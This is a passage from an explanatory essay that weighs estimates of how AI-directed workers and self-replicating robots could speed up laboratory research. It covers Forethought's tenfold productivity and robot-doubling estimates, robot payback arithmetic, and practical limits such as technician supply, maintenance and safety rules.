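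These numbers are partly estimates. 박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the study classified 207,049 research sessions with Claude and surveyed 528 researchers. But the hours that scientists spend on each task come from a database of 7,262 research tasks, which its creators built with language models and checked against thousands of papers and laboratory protocols. The share of handwork is therefore partly a language model's estimate, and Anthropic's economists present the speed-ups as scenarios, not forecasts. The figures also count working hours rather than calendar days. A scientist can write a grant application while her cells grow and lose no working hours, but her experiment still takes a week.

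### Directed people first, robots later

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society, has made estimates for physical work in general. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that once AI can do most thinking, physical production will grow in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, much as Amodei imagines a model directing experiments. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, extremely small machines, known as nanotechnology, do the building.

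AI directing human workers comes first because this stage needs only better software. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI could watch and advise each of them, as LabOS does with scientists. Forethought estimates the possible gain in output partly from existing gaps in productivity. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Output could double again if office workers whose jobs had disappeared moved into manual work. Multiplying these factors gives a gain of 9 to 12 times, and Forethought settles on about 10.

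The differences between workers and between firms come from research on productivity, but multiplying them is a guess. The best firms are so productive partly because they hire the best workers and buy better machines, so multiplying counts some of the same advantage twice. Advice also may not turn an average worker into an excellent one. The Active Site trial, the closest thing to a laboratory test of the estimate, found no clear benefit from access to models. The trial doesn't refute the estimate, because its models only answered questions and didn't watch or give orders, but researchers haven't observed anything close to the estimate.

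For the second stage, Forethought estimates how long robots would take to double their own number, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI that controls robots as well as people control their bodies. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. American factories produce about half the value of their buildings and machines each year, so they could in principle duplicate those buildings and machines in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

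A second calculation starts from the price of a humanoid robot, which Forethought puts at roughly $100,000. If the robot worked day and night and twice as well as the average labourer, it would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens the doubling time to one or two years to account for building the robot factories, then shortens it because AI would replace paid planners and engineers. Forethought concludes in the main text that the doubling time would be around a year but gives "a few years" in an appendix, which suggests the estimate is imprecise.

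Another argument for early robots is that a person who can do any remote job can usually learn to operate a crane or a robot arm from a distance, so an AI that could do every remote job probably could too. GPT-6 Astra's success with robot arms is consistent with this. Robots also may not need perfect hands, since people who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split metal hook that has almost no sense of touch.

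According to one analysis of the jobs needed to build factories, power plants and more robots, based on US occupational data, only about a third of the tasks need movement and dexterity. Half of that manual work is in factories, where engineers can remove most of the variation. Maintenance and repair are the hardest to automate because every breakdown is different.

Work in a research laboratory is more like the repair work than factory work, because once an experiment is routine enough for a factory, its result is usually already known. Research was also intentionally omitted from the breakdown, because building more robots to an existing design doesn't require any. The breakdown is therefore better evidence about how quickly robots could become plentiful than about whether they could do a biologist's work.

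### Technicians, wages and robots that break

Neither route is as easy as the estimates suggest. A model that directs people needs trained people, and training takes time. Office workers who moved into laboratories would start like Active Site's beginners, few of whom completed the core tasks. Forethought's estimates don't cover the supply of laboratory technicians, so the tenfold gain may not apply to them.

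Robots have an advantage here. Each new technician has to be trained to grow cells, but once one robot can do it, engineers can copy its software to a thousand others. They still have to build, install and calibrate each machine. Hiring is probably faster if laboratories need to double the amount of manual work they do next year, but there may not be enough people to hire if they need a hundred times as much.

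How a robot's cost compares with a worker's depends mostly on how well the robot works. With Forethought's figures of $100,000 for a robot and $40,000 a year for a labourer, the five-month payback assumes that the robot does the work of six people. A robot that works three times as many hours as a person but at half the speed does the work of one and a half people, worth $60,000 a year, and takes 20 months to pay for itself. If maintenance costs $20,000 a year, it takes 30 months. Replacing a technician who earns more than a labourer would shorten these times, and a robot that ruined one batch in ten would lengthen them. The speed and maintenance cost are made up for this example, and only the prices and wages come from the market.

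Existing automated laboratories are expensive and can do few kinds of experiments. The A-Lab is far faster than a person at baking powders, but it still needs a graduate student's help when a rack jams. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder, and that the cost can be prohibitive. More robots would also mean more jams, so a laboratory might replace some of its technicians with people who repair robots.

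Safety rules slow experiments whether people or robots do the work. A person needs training and permission before handling a dangerous virus, and a robot strong enough to injure someone needs a barrier or a speed limit. Robots have the advantage where the danger is to the worker, as with radioactive samples. A drug trial that has to follow patients for two years takes just as long if a robot hands out the pills. Codreanu expects clinical testing, repeated experiments and expert judgement to remain necessary even if models become very good.

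Forethought also points out that some research may have to wait for industry to build the equipment it needs. Robot bodies wouldn't let a model see a virus without an electron microscope.

The least certain of these estimates is how research time divides between thinking, handwork and waiting. A laboratory could easily measure its own split by recording, for a month, whether each unfinished experiment was waiting for a decision, a person to do the handwork, an instrument or a reaction. If most were waiting for a person to do the handwork, the laboratory should compare the prices of a robot and another technician.
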